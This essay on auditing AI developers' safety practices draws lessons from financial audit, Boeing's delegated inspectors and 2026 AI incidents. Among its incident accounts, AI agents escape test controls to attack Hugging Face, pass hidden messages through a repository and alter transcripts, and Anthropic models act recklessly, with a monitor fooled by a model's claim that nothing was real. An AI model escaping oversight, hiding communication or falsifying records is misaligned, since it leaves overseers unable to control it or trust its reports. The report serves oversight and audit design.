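Anthropic shared control of these tests with a partner, Irregular, which had built the environments. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environments had internet access even though Anthropic had told the models they did not, and neither company noticed. Anthropic listed several checks that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, such as testing the connections beforehand, monitoring the runs live and reading the transcripts more thoroughly.

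The transcripts had documented serious incidents for months before anyone found them. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed the incidents either, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Once Anthropic searched the transcripts, it identified all three cases within two days. Records still need someone to review them, but without them Anthropic would have had little to search.

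Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. In a major effort that spring to improve security, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and most had met them by early summer. But the effort had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. No criterion covered this gap, so a team could meet all its criteria without addressing it.

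Anthropic's automated monitors caught flawed training environments, such as those that rewarded cheating, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives. The company was creating environments faster than it could vet them. It is now tightening the rules for dismissing a flag.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January. Its first search had missed the relevant transcripts, and staff came across them while collecting material for METR's independent investigation. Preparing for outside review thus exposed the gap before METR had read anything. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

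It also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, largely because the models had written that they believed the targets were simulated. After more thorough tests, it concluded that the models had also misread evidence to suit their task and had acted recklessly. In its audits before release, it had found no sign of misbehaviour this severe. One of its new monitors would still have missed the most worrying incident, because it accepted the model's written claim that nothing was real. This is Power's problem in a new form, since the monitor relied on an account from the system it was checking.

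Anthropic takes a blameless approach and treats the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It names no employee who should have checked the connection. Its new rules are clearer about the duties of outside partners, who must verify before every evaluation that the environment is isolated, confirm that the task is solvable and monitor the run live.

### Whom California holds answerable

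California's November lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in is against two organisations, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). By contrast, the Florida Attorney General's complaint in a separate case about harm to ChatGPT users also seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, says the Hugging Face break-in was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He alleges that the company created a public nuisance and engaged in unfair business practices. The state also says OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, while assuring the public that it tested models under strict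 controls and constant oversight (CBS News, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). If the state is right, those assurances described safeguards that OpenAI did not properly carry out.

OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found. It cites its published reports and strengthened safeguards. No court has tested the allegations, but the May and June warnings are directly relevant to whether the attack was foreseeable.

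California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000, though it could count them differently. A court order to secure and monitor the tests would probably matter more.

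### Signs of a working process

An outsider who wants to know whether a developer's safety process works could look for the following:

- Corrective actions change code, equipment or schedules. If nearly all of them change documents, as in *Audit masquerade*, the auditors may not be reaching the hazards.
- Whoever approves a safety case has read it and can point to its weakest part. QinetiQ's staff could not have done this for the Nimrod.
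- Every open hazard has an owner and a deadline, and nobody calls the work complete before then. BAE Systems handed over a safety case in which most of the hazards were open or unclassified.
- Staff try to defeat a safeguard before relying on it. One attempt to connect to the internet could have revealed the mistake that Anthropic and Irregular both missed.
- A serious alert stops the work until someone with authority restarts it, and that person sees earlier warnings from other teams. OpenAI's evaluation kept running after the alert of 27 June, and the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know what others had seen.
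- The company measures whether harm and near misses become rarer, not just whether staff complete the check. Ontario's hospitals reported nearly perfect use of the surgical checklist with little to show for it.
- Reviews sometimes produce unwelcome results, and the company publishes them. Anthropic had to report a fourth incident and withdraw part of its explanation of the first three.

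## Can employees audit their own employer?

Employees discovered many of the problems behind the break-ins of 2026. OpenAI's staff noticed agents passing messages through the software repository, and Anthropic's staff found all four of their company's incidents in old transcripts. An AI developer could assign some employees to check the safety work of the others. But the company sets those employees' pay and can fire them, so a board or a regulator needs some reason to believe their reports that a control works.

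### What employees can see

Much of what an auditor needs to know about an AI developer is known to its employees but not written down. In 2025 Anthropic assessed the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would commit sabotage, for example by tampering with safety research or stealing a copy of itself. Sam Bowman recalls in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that most of the work was finding out who would notice if the model did something strange, whom they would tell, whether an automatic system would page somebody, and how quickly that person would respond. The team had to talk to hundreds of people. It also found a file permissions problem that nobody had been tracking, which mattered for two or three of the nine routes to catastrophe it was considering. An outsider could ask the same questions but would need longer to learn whom to ask.

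Employees can also start earlier than outsiders. Anthropic now reviews a model before staff begin to use it widely. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that this early review is much shorter than the full one and consists mostly of discussions among key people. An outside organisation could hardly negotiate access in that time. Employees are also still there months later, when somebody should check whether the promised fixes were made.

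The third advantage is secrecy. In-house auditors work on the company's own secure systems, so the company doesn't have to send anyone its most sensitive material, such as a model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to run the model).

This inside view can help employees find problems that outsiders miss. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, who ran internal audit at the telephone company WorldCom, and her team uncovered a fraud of about $3.8 billion that the outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had not caught.

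### What the company holds over them

The simplest objection is that an employee who embarrasses a manager may be punished for it. The manager can do this without firing anyone, through a poor performance rating, a smaller bonus or a dull next assignment, and can find a respectable reason for each.

Owning shares makes the problem worse, because it gives employees a financial interest in favorable findings even if no manager interferes. If a reviewer owns $2 million of the company's shares, and reporting a critical finding would delay a launch and lower the share price by 5%, the report would cost the reviewer $100,000. A stock market listing, such as Anthropic's in November 2026, makes shares more valuable to the employees who hold them, because they can sell them at a price published daily.

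Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) prohibits financial interests only for outside reviewers. Extending the ban to internal reviewers would disqualify any who hold shares in the company.

A listing also makes a remedy easier. Once the shares trade publicly, a company can require its employee auditors to sell them and can pay the auditors in cash instead. They would have to sell when they join the audit team, because an auditor who has found an unpublished danger can't lawfully trade on that knowledge. The company would also need to convert to cash any shares it has promised them but not yet delivered. International standards similarly advise banks not to tie the pay of risk and audit staff to the results of the businesses they check.

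Paying employees only in cash would not remove the bias that comes from loyalty. People often join an AI developer because they believe it is more careful than its rivals, and they may see a damaging finding as helping those rivals. They also share their colleagues' assumptions, which can lead them to approve something unsafe without any financial motive, as the engineers who kept clearing the space shuttle's damaged O-rings did.

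### How internal audit protects the auditor

Other industries have had decades to work on this problem, and their usual answer is an internal audit function that follows the standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors. The board, normally through its audit committee, approves the hiring, firing and pay of the chief audit executive, who heads the function. An executive who dislikes a finding therefore can't simply fire the chief audit executive or cut their pay.

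The board also approves the audit plan. The chief audit executive assesses the company's biggest risks and proposes what to examine over roughly the next year. Without such a plan, managers could invite the auditors only into the parts of the company that were in good order.

Auditors have free access to records, systems and people but must not audit their own recent work. The institute's standards presume that auditors are biased about any activity they ran within the previous 12 months. This rule causes more problems at an AI developer than at a bank. The people who best understand a test for dangerous abilities are those who recently built it, and by the time they are allowed to audit it, the company may have stopped using it.

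Suppose the plan includes the company's release gate. The auditors might proceed like this:

1. They choose ten past releases themselves, so that managers can't offer only the tidy ones.
2. They ask for the approval, the test results and the time of each, and find that two approvals came after the release.
3. They interview the people involved and learn that the software lets a product manager go ahead while an approval is pending.
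4. They agree with the owner of the software on a repair and a date.
5. They report the finding to the executives and the audit committee.
6. After the date has passed, they try to release a dummy model without approval.

If the executives choose not to fix the weakness and the chief audit executive considers this unacceptable, the standards require the chief audit executive to take the matter to the board.

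An auditor with a direct line to the board still needs someone there who wants to hear the findings. Cooper reported partly to WorldCom's finance chief, who was running the fraud and asked her to postpone the audit. She went to the chairman of the audit committee instead. Internal Auditor's *When audit committees want to hear no evil from internal audit* recounts that he told her, "I'm about to blow up this company," and was reluctant to call a meeting, though he did call it.

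### The argument for AI developers

In 2023, Schuett made the first full argument for internal audit at AI developers. His main concern was what the board knows. Most directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. A chief risk officer can give them an estimate of how large a risk is, and a chief audit executive can tell them how far to trust it, for example by pointing out flaws in the method behind it.

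Schuett gave several reasons to distrust a developer's tests of its own models. The company may not test for some abilities at all. Laboratory results may not hold in the outside world. The people running the tests may also be those who trained the model and want it released. Internal auditors could examine how the company chooses its tests and sit in on discussions of the results, where they could challenge convenient interpretations.

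Employees could also take their concerns to internal auditors, who would then raise them with the board. An engineer could give the auditors confidential details without sending anything outside the company. This would have been useful at OpenAI, where the dispute over the three dismissed researchers centered on their contacts with outsiders.

Schuett acknowledges that audits take up researchers' time and can delay a launch, that executives find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people know both auditing and advanced AI. He would hire some auditors and teach them about AI, and train some AI specialists in auditing. He also cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. These studies mostly report correlations, though, and a well-run company may have both good auditors and little fraud.

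When Schuett wrote, no AI developer seemed to have an internal audit function for these risks. Large listed companies such as Google's parent and Meta do have internal audit departments, but financial auditors don't necessarily know how to examine a test of a model's skill with biological weapons. The EU's code of practice has since listed the head of internal audit as an example of who should provide assurance, and the internal teams promised under the White House Accord could grow into something similar. In December 2025 Gomez and colleagues still found little evidence that anyone was checking developers' governance and organisational controls as a whole. Outside assessments mostly covered particular abilities of individual models, along with standard security certificates.

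### Choosing what to audit

Gomez and colleagues turned Schuett's proposal into a set of design choices. The first is scope:

| Level | A question auditors might test | How fast the answer dates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the safeguards hold when a skilled attacker tries to get round them? | Fast, as attackers find new methods | Whether someone could steal the model |
| System | Do the filters and monitors run everywhere they should, and does anyone act on the alerts? | More slowly | How dangerous the model is without them |
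| Governance | Did the right people approve the release, with the right information? | Slowest | Whether the controls they relied on work |

Audits of the model are the most direct, but they are also the most expensive and delay releases the most. Governance audits are cheap but can miss everything important. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit agency Equifax, which in 2017 had written policies and a risk register but left open known security holes that hackers then used.

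An incident at Anthropic is a good reason to start with systems. The company had filters to stop people from using its models to develop biological and chemical weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and talk to its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have blocked, so no alert reached a reviewer.

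A test of the model would have shown that the filters worked, and a governance audit would have shown that the right people had approved them. But an auditor who listed every route to the model and sent a forbidden request through each one would probably have found the gap in a day. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap in its August 2026 risk report, but it had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

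### Staff, frequency and access

The company must also decide whether its own employees or an outside firm should do the internal audit work. Employees know the organisation and keep sensitive information inside it, but outsiders may doubt that the company can assess itself impartially. An outside firm can start quickly and brings tested methods and experience of other companies. However, it needs access to sensitive material and may be lenient with a client to which it hopes to sell consulting. The British bank Monzo fully outsourced its internal audit in 2018, then combined in-house and outside auditors, and by 2024 did most of the work in-house.

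Gomez and colleagues lean towards a mixed model, in which an internal chief audit executive controls the audit plan and brings in outside specialists for particular audits. The most sensitive documents can stay with internal staff. This arrangement suits AI developers well, provided someone decides in advance who is responsible for following up each finding. Otherwise the employee and the specialist can each assume that the other will do it.

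Auditing often enough is harder. Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major model appears about every 110 days. At that rate, about three major models would be released between yearly audits. Even a rapid audit in response to an incident takes six to eight weeks.

In the hypothetical case, where the release is nine days away, internal auditors could not determine whether the three failed tests are faulty. They could have helped months earlier by asking who chose the pass mark and whether anyone had checked the tests. They could also check afterwards whether staff had followed the rules for exceptions.

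Software can do some audits continuously. It could check every hour that a test environment has no internet connection, or raise an alarm when a filter that normally flags a few hundred messages a day flags none. Staff have fewer requests to answer than in a traditional audit. But somebody has to audit the software too, and it collects large amounts of sensitive data in one place.

The last choice is access. Gomez and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information:

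- *Structural* information includes organisation charts and board minutes. It shows who is supposed to decide.
- *Procedural* information covers how a control is meant to work, such as the instructions for responding to an alert.
- *Operational* information comes from interviews and incident records, and shows what people do under pressure.
- *Technical* information includes logs, code and the model itself.

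An auditor with only the first two can judge whether a control is well designed but not whether it works. A company can let auditors read the most dangerous material for a limited time, or in a monitored room from which they can't take copies. If even that is too risky, the auditors should report that they can offer only limited assurance and explain what they could not examine. Otherwise, a board that reads "no problems found" might assume the auditors looked everywhere.

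### Anthropic's internal critics

Anthropic has the best-documented internal review of any AI developer. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was very low. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote a separate critique. They belonged to a different team, Alignment Stress-Testing, which looks for ways Anthropic's safety methods could fail. They had evidence that was not in the report, checked its facts and analyzed many of the results themselves.

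The reviewers agreed with the report's conclusion but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. Bowman and colleagues did not accept every criticism, and published the report with some disagreements unresolved. This is a good sign, because if every criticism had disappeared before publication, a reader could not have told whether the authors had answered the critics or worn them down. The two reviews also led Anthropic to revise its account of how sabotage might happen, and contributed to changes in how it trained models.

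Outsiders have read the critique from the start. METR received an unredacted draft while reviewing the same report (METR, 2025) and another for Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). An outsider who has seen a draft can notice if the final version is less critical. For its later reports, Anthropic has also asked the internal team to comment on whether particular redactions in the public version were justified.

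This is more open than most internal auditing, since companies rarely publish their auditors' reports. In other ways it falls well short of internal audit. Anthropic's policy gives the board no part in choosing, paying or removing the internal reviewers. They respond to a document that other employees wrote, whereas internal auditors would choose what to examine from a plan approved by the board. Someone reviewing a report can spot a weak argument, but is less likely to discover that a filter everyone believes is on is actually off. The policy also doesn't require the reviewers to test whether anyone has fixed the problems they found.

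Reviewers' careers can also depend on the people whose work they review. Hubinger, who went on to lead alignment science at Anthropic, has not been a timid critic, but a less confident reviewer might hesitate to attack the work of people who could soon be colleagues or managers.

Employees also supply some of the evidence. Anthropic surveys its staff about their use of its models to help judge how far the models are automating AI research. An internal reviewer who has filled in the survey is therefore partly reviewing their own opinion. METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* (2026) recommended that the survey use a larger sample, different framing and more detailed answer options.

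The closest Anthropic's policy comes to internal audit is one sentence committing the company to regular internal reviews of whether it is implementing the policy, without specifying who conducts them or who sees the results. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that an earlier review of this kind had found that one set of tests was completed three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The second lapse is more serious, because a model that seems harmless in a weak test may not be. Anthropic judged that none of the lapses had posed more than minimal risk, and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. Both decisions may have been right, but internal auditors, who would not have had to meet the testing deadline, would have given the board a second opinion on them.

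As thezvi notes, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the August 2026 risk report, so scrutiny of the report depended more on the internal critique.

### Auditors under pressure

Even a proper internal audit function comes under pressure. Larry Rittenberg, an emeritus professor of accounting, and Patricia Miller, a partner at the accounting firm Deloitte, surveyed about 500 chief audit executives in North America for a study published in 2015, as Wisconsin School of Business' *Internal auditors face intense political pressures to influence findings* describes. Accounting Today's *Corporate Pressure Threatens Objectivity of Internal Auditors* gives the main results:

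- 54.7% had received an instruction to leave out or change an important finding at least once.
- 49.0% had received an instruction to stay away from a high-risk area.
- 31.5% had received an instruction to audit a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against somebody.

In a worldwide survey of more than 14,500 audit professionals of all ranks, 23% reported pressure to suppress or substantially change a valid finding, and another 11% preferred not to answer. The share is probably higher among heads of audit, because an executive who wants a report changed will usually go to the person in charge of it. These answers can cover a whole career and may include auditors who resisted the pressure. Auditors who had faced pressure may also have been more likely to respond to the survey.

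The second result is the most worrying for an AI developer. Someone can still leak a suppressed finding, because a draft exists and a few people remember it, but an audit that never took place has no findings to leak. If an executive had persuaded the auditors to examine only public releases because internal research was "moving too fast to audit", the auditors would have missed everything that led to the attack on Hugging Face. If only the board can change the audit plan, auditors have a reason to refuse such a request.

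The third result concerns whether employees will speak to auditors at all. Staff who have seen an audit used to punish someone will treat the next auditor as a threat and answer guardedly.

Executives who manipulate an audit don't always have selfish motives. Miller's definition of political pressure includes manipulation by leaders to protect the organisation, which an executive might sincerely see as a duty during a lawsuit.

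Managers can also put pressure on auditors through the budget. One Australian auditor quoted in Accountants Daily's *Internal auditors ‘bullied into silence’* said that senior managers wanted fewer audits because they did not want to see more unresolved problems. Hiring an outside firm does not solve the problem. The same article reports that executives at the Star casino company "basically went berserk" when they read a critical report on the company by the accounting firm KPMG.

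### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

In aviation, some company employees go beyond internal audit and make decisions for the government. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every detail of a new aircraft, so it lets manufacturers appoint some of their own staff to do much of the checking for it. Boeing has had more than 1,000 such employees. The FAA used to choose these people, and they reported to its engineers, but by the time Boeing developed the 737 MAX, the company chose them and they reported to Boeing managers.

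Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. The US House transportation committee investigated, and its final report in 2020 included a survey that Boeing had conducted among its delegated employees in 2016, during the aircraft's certification. Of those who responded, 39% had perceived undue pressure, and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it.

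The committee also described a simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and considered the result catastrophic. Four of the employees who acted for the FAA knew about it, and the committee found no sign that any of them told the agency. The survey can't show that pressure kept these four silent. They may have thought that training would solve the problem, or that somebody else had reported it. But the FAA relied on them for information from inside Boeing, and it did not learn what they knew.

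The committee found that FAA managers had also sometimes overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing, for example over how well the 737 MAX protected its rudder cables. Making the reviewers government employees would therefore not have been enough by itself.

In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the people a manufacturer selects and prohibited managers from interfering with their work. Boeing moved these employees under managers separate from its aircraft programmes. In February 2024 an expert panel ordered by Congress judged that the reorganisation had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that some remained, particularly in setting salaries and ranking employees for lay-offs.

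Allegations against Boeing illustrate the panel's concern. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million against the company for safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague with delegated FAA authority to approve a 737 MAX to meet the company's delivery schedule, although the colleague had correctly found that the aircraft did not meet the standards.

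The FAA has kept the system, renewing Boeing's authority in May 2025 for three years. In September 2025 it also let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with the agency's own inspectors. This lets the FAA compare the faults found by each group. If its inspectors find many more than Boeing's employees do, the difference needs explaining. An AI developer could set up a similar comparison by having outsiders repeat a random sample of its internal reviews.

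### A short test of independence

A board member or regulator who receives a reassuring report from an employee can ask five questions about the person who wrote it:

| Question | Reassuring answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who appointed them? | A board committee without executives | The head of the team under review |
| Who sets their pay? | The same committee, in cash | A manager, with shares or a bonus that depends on launches |
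| Who decides on their promotion? | Someone outside the teams they review | A manager whose work they may have to criticise next |
| Who can dismiss them? | Only the board, with written reasons | An executive, or anyone who can abolish their post in a reorganisation |
| Who receives their report unedited? | The board, no later than the executives | Executives first, with time to ask for changes |

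If the auditor is junior, the chief audit executive may make the first four decisions, and the questions then apply to that executive. The last answer is the easiest to verify because a board member can ask for the auditor's first draft and compare it with the version that reached the board.

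## How external auditors use the work of internal reviewers

An AI developer's employees may already have tested many of its safety controls before an external auditor arrives. Repeating all their tests could take months, but if the auditor accepted the results unchecked, the audit would only give the board the employees' opinion again. Financial auditors face the same choice at any company with an internal audit function, and they follow written rules on how far to rely on its work.

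### The procedure in financial auditing

The international rules are in the IAASB's *ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013). The IAASB is the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, and countries such as Britain and Australia use their own versions of its standard. The American equivalent, AS 2605, belongs to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, or PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of listed companies. It dates from 1991, and the IIA has urged the board to modernise it. Under both standards, the external auditor does roughly the following:

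1. Judge whether the internal auditors are objective, competent and systematic.
2. Choose which of their work to rely on.
3. Keep the questions that need the most judgement.
4. Read the internal reports and repeat some of the tests.
5. Compare the results and reconsider how much to rely on.
6. Give an opinion, and take sole responsibility for it.

Internal auditors' objectivity depends mostly on whom they report to and who controls their jobs and pay. The PCAOB also has external auditors check whether the company stops internal auditors from examining areas where they recently worked or will work next. The IAASB does not let competence make up for weak objectivity, or the reverse. If the internal auditors fail on objectivity, competence or method, the external auditor can't use their work.

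ISA 610 treats checks by people outside an objective, competent and systematic audit function as company controls rather than internal audit, and the external auditor may need to test them. Anthropic's internal critiques of its risk reports would probably count as controls, because the board has no part in choosing or paying the critics. An external auditor could examine whether the critiques catch errors, but could not use them as a substitute for audit work.

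The external auditor relies less on internal work as the risk rises and as the test calls for more judgement. Internal auditors can count the stock in a warehouse, for example, but the external auditor has to decide whether the company's major accounting estimates are reasonable. In the invented release case, an external auditor might accept the internal auditors' evidence that staff ran all 40 safety tests, but would have to decide alone whether the three failures matter. Using internal work therefore saves the external auditor the least work on the most dangerous risks, which tend to need the most judgement.

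Repeating a test (reperformance) gives the external auditor better evidence than interviewing the internal auditors or reading their files. The external auditor can re-examine the same items or examine similar ones. Neither standard requires the auditor to reperform every piece of internal work, but both require some reperformance. QinetiQ's review of the Nimrod safety case would not have met even the simpler requirement to read the work under review.

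The external auditor has a reason to take these steps seriously because it alone is responsible for its opinion. Under the PCAOB's rules, an auditor can sometimes divide responsibility with another accounting firm, but never with the client's internal auditors, so it can't blame them if its opinion is wrong.

### An example with 40 controls

Suppose an AI developer has 40 safety controls. Its internal auditors tested 30 of them this year and concluded that all 30 work. The external auditor considers the internal auditors objective and competent enough to rely partly on their work.

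Nobody has tested the other 10 controls, so the external auditor tests them directly. It is also worth asking why the internal auditors left them out, since an executive may have steered them away. The external auditor then chooses 10 of the 30 tested controls to test again, mostly those with the highest risk or the most room for judgement. The two sets of results agree on eight controls and disagree on two:

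- *Closing accounts.* The internal auditors had read records showing that staff closed the accounts of people who left the company. The external auditor tries to log in to a sample of those accounts, and three still work.
- *Answering alerts.* The internal auditors had set off an alert on a Tuesday morning, and an engineer answered within four minutes. The external auditor sets one off at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, and nobody answers for two hours.

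The external auditor should first check the new tests for mistakes. For example, the three accounts might belong to people who have returned as contractors. If the findings are correct, the external auditor reports both failures to the executives and the board. Agreement on the other eight of the 10 controls does not make up for these failures, because a thief needs only one working account.

Next, the external auditor has to find out why the internal tests missed the problems. In this example, the internal auditors relied on a record in one case and tested under easy conditions in the other. Their files show that they tested eight of the remaining 20 controls in the same ways, so the external auditor also retests those eight. If all eight work, the external auditor may still rely on the internal results for the last 12. The external auditor will then have tested 28 controls directly instead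 of the 20 originally planned.

If the external auditor can't explain the disagreements, it has no good way to tell which results are reliable. If the 10 controls had been a random sample, two errors would suggest about four more among the other 20, though a sample this small is consistent with anything from none to about a dozen. The external auditor picked the riskiest controls, so the others may have fewer errors, but that is a guess. The safest course is to test all 20.

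The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) requires external auditors to reconsider their opinion of the internal auditors and how much of their work to rely on. Without this requirement, an external auditor might correct individual results but leave the rest of the audit plan unchanged.

### Employees who work under the external auditor

In the example, the internal auditors had finished their tests before the external auditor arrived. Under a different arrangement, called direct assistance, internal auditors carry out tests for the external auditor, who directs, supervises and reviews their work.

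ISA 610 allows direct assistance from internal auditors only within limits. The company must agree in writing to let them follow the external auditor's instructions and not to interfere. The internal auditors must agree to keep certain matters confidential and to report any threat to their objectivity. They can't make significant judgements or help decide how far the external auditor should rely on internal audit. For example, an internal auditor may check how long customers' bills have gone unpaid, but the external auditor judges how much of the money the company is likely to lose.

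Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), considered these limits too weak. The FRC (2013) objected that direct assistance lets people who are not independent of a company do part of its audit, although shareholders expect the whole audit team to be independent. It banned direct assistance for audits of accounting periods ending on or after 15 June 2014. The AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 610 Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013) bans it in Australia, and Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA (2022), prohibits it too. All three countries still let external auditors use work that internal auditors have done as part of their normal job.

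The ban on direct assistance, in which employees work under the external auditor's supervision, makes it clearer whose work is whose. When an external auditor relies on an internal report, the files show what came from employees and how the auditor tested it. With direct assistance, employees' work becomes part of the external audit itself. It can still seem backwards to ban direct assistance but allow reliance on internal reports, because the auditor has more control over an employee working under supervision than over tests that the employee finished months ago. Accountancy Age's *FRC draws line between internal and external audit staff* (2013) reported that some accountants did not see direct assistance as a "real threat" to independence.

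In February 2014, South Africa's audit regulator, the IRBA, planned to ban external auditors from using internal auditors as direct assistance. It dropped the plan in May, after consulting on how widely auditors used such assistance. According to the IRBA's *The use of direct assistance by internal audit to an external auditor* (2014), it decided to inspect auditors' files for compliance with the limits on the practice. The United States also allows direct assistance.

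A ban can also discourage useful contact. The Chartered IIA, the professional body for internal auditors in Britain and Ireland, makes this complaint in its *Response to the Proposed International Standard on Sustainability Assurance (ISSA) (UK) 5000* (2025). It cites Donald Brydon's 2019 review of British auditing, in which he reported often hearing that the rules on using internal audit were so complex that external auditors made "very limited use" of it. The Chartered IIA has an interest in more work for its members, but Brydon, who had no such interest, also wanted the rules reviewed.

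AI auditors will find it hard to avoid direct assistance. An auditor who wants every security alert from June, for example, may have to ask an engineer to extract them, because only employees know the system or have permission to use it. The auditor can still choose the dates without notice, watch the engineer run the search, and compare the number of alerts with a count from another system. These precautions are especially important if the engineer helped build the control being audited.

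### When two reviewers miss the same flaw

A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose each of them misses 20% of the flaws in a developer's safety work. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same flaw only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If their errors are correlated, the figure is higher:

**Chance that both miss a flaw = p² + ρp(1 − p)**

Here *p* is each reviewer's chance of missing the flaw. The correlation, *ρ* (rho), is 0 if the reviewers miss flaws independently and 1 if they always miss the same ones. If *p* is 0.2 and *ρ* is 0.5, the chance that both miss the flaw is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 12%. That is three times the 4% for independent reviewers, even though each reviewer's own chance of missing the flaw is the same.

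A second reviewer whose errors are independent of the first's catches 80% of the flaws that the first missed. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer catches only 40% of those flaws, and both reviewers miss 12% of all flaws. A less skilled second reviewer can therefore be more useful if their errors are independent. If that reviewer misses 40% of flaws, both reviewers miss only 8% (0.2 × 0.4).

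Three things in particular raise the correlation:

- *Shared data.* If an AI agent has altered a transcript, as some of OpenAI's did, everyone who reads that transcript may reach the same wrong conclusion.
- *Shared assumptions.* Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular were separate companies, but neither noticed that their test environments had internet access.
- *A shared employer.* Two employees may both avoid a subject that would anger the same executive.

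An external auditor who repeats an internal test with the same software and data may expose a false or careless report, but will also repeat any flaw in the test's design. If the internal testers used weak prompts that failed to bring out a model's hacking ability, an auditor using the same prompts will also miss it. The auditor should therefore repeat some tests exactly and design others from scratch.

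A developer could estimate the correlation between two reviewers' errors, which an organisation chart doesn't show, by planting known flaws for both to find. Suppose it plants 50 flaws and each reviewer misses 10. If their errors are independent, they should have about two misses in common. If they have six in common, the correlation is about 0.5. Fifty flaws would give only a rough estimate, and planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, but the exercise could show that an expensive second review adds little.

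### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels for AI developers. At higher levels, the auditor sees more, spends longer and relies less on the company's unverified claims.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor can find | What the auditor still has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system; some private documents; interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policies | Most of the company's statements are true |
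| 2: moderate | Months at least | Some of the systems' inner workings; samples of logs; full safety cases; interviews across the company | Negligence; selective reporting of results; staff ignoring policy | The samples are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| 3: high | Several years | All models in full; internal messages about safety; any process or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
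| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; inspection of hardware; unannounced visits | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Nobody has invented a completely new way to evade the checks |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought level 1 was already achievable and hoped level 2 would be by mid-2026. They thought heavy investment might make level 3 possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, but they were unsure about both. Their very rough cost estimates range from $300,000–$600,000 for a level 1 audit to several million dollars a year for levels 3 and 4. Even the higher figure is small compared with an AI developer's revenue, so expertise and access will probably be harder to obtain than money.

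The levels differ most in how auditors use the company's own evidence. At level 1, an auditor might conclude that a three-week test found no sign that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That conclusion depends heavily on what the company says about the model, and readers can infer little from it about the company's other systems. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that level 1 would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields.

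Level 2 is closer to the financial procedure. Auditors read the company's documents to save time but base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather directly. They repeat a sample of the company's model tests, read the records of its decisions and ask staff how those decisions happen in practice. They also check that the model they examined is the one the company has deployed. At level 3, auditors verify every material part of a safety case directly.

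Brundage and colleagues think internal audit alone is too dependent on the company to give outsiders credible assurance. The IAASB agrees that internal auditors lack the independence required of external auditors, but it lets external auditors use internal auditors' work after testing it. The two positions are compatible. At level 2, for example, internal auditors could confirm that staff completed the required approvals, leaving the external auditor more time to judge whether the approvals made sense.

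Even a reliable internal test may cover the wrong system. For example, internal reviewers may test the public version of a model while the developer also uses a research version with fewer safeguards. An auditor who relies on internal tests therefore needs a complete list of the systems in use, from a source other than the team that chose which systems to test.

### What AI auditors still lack

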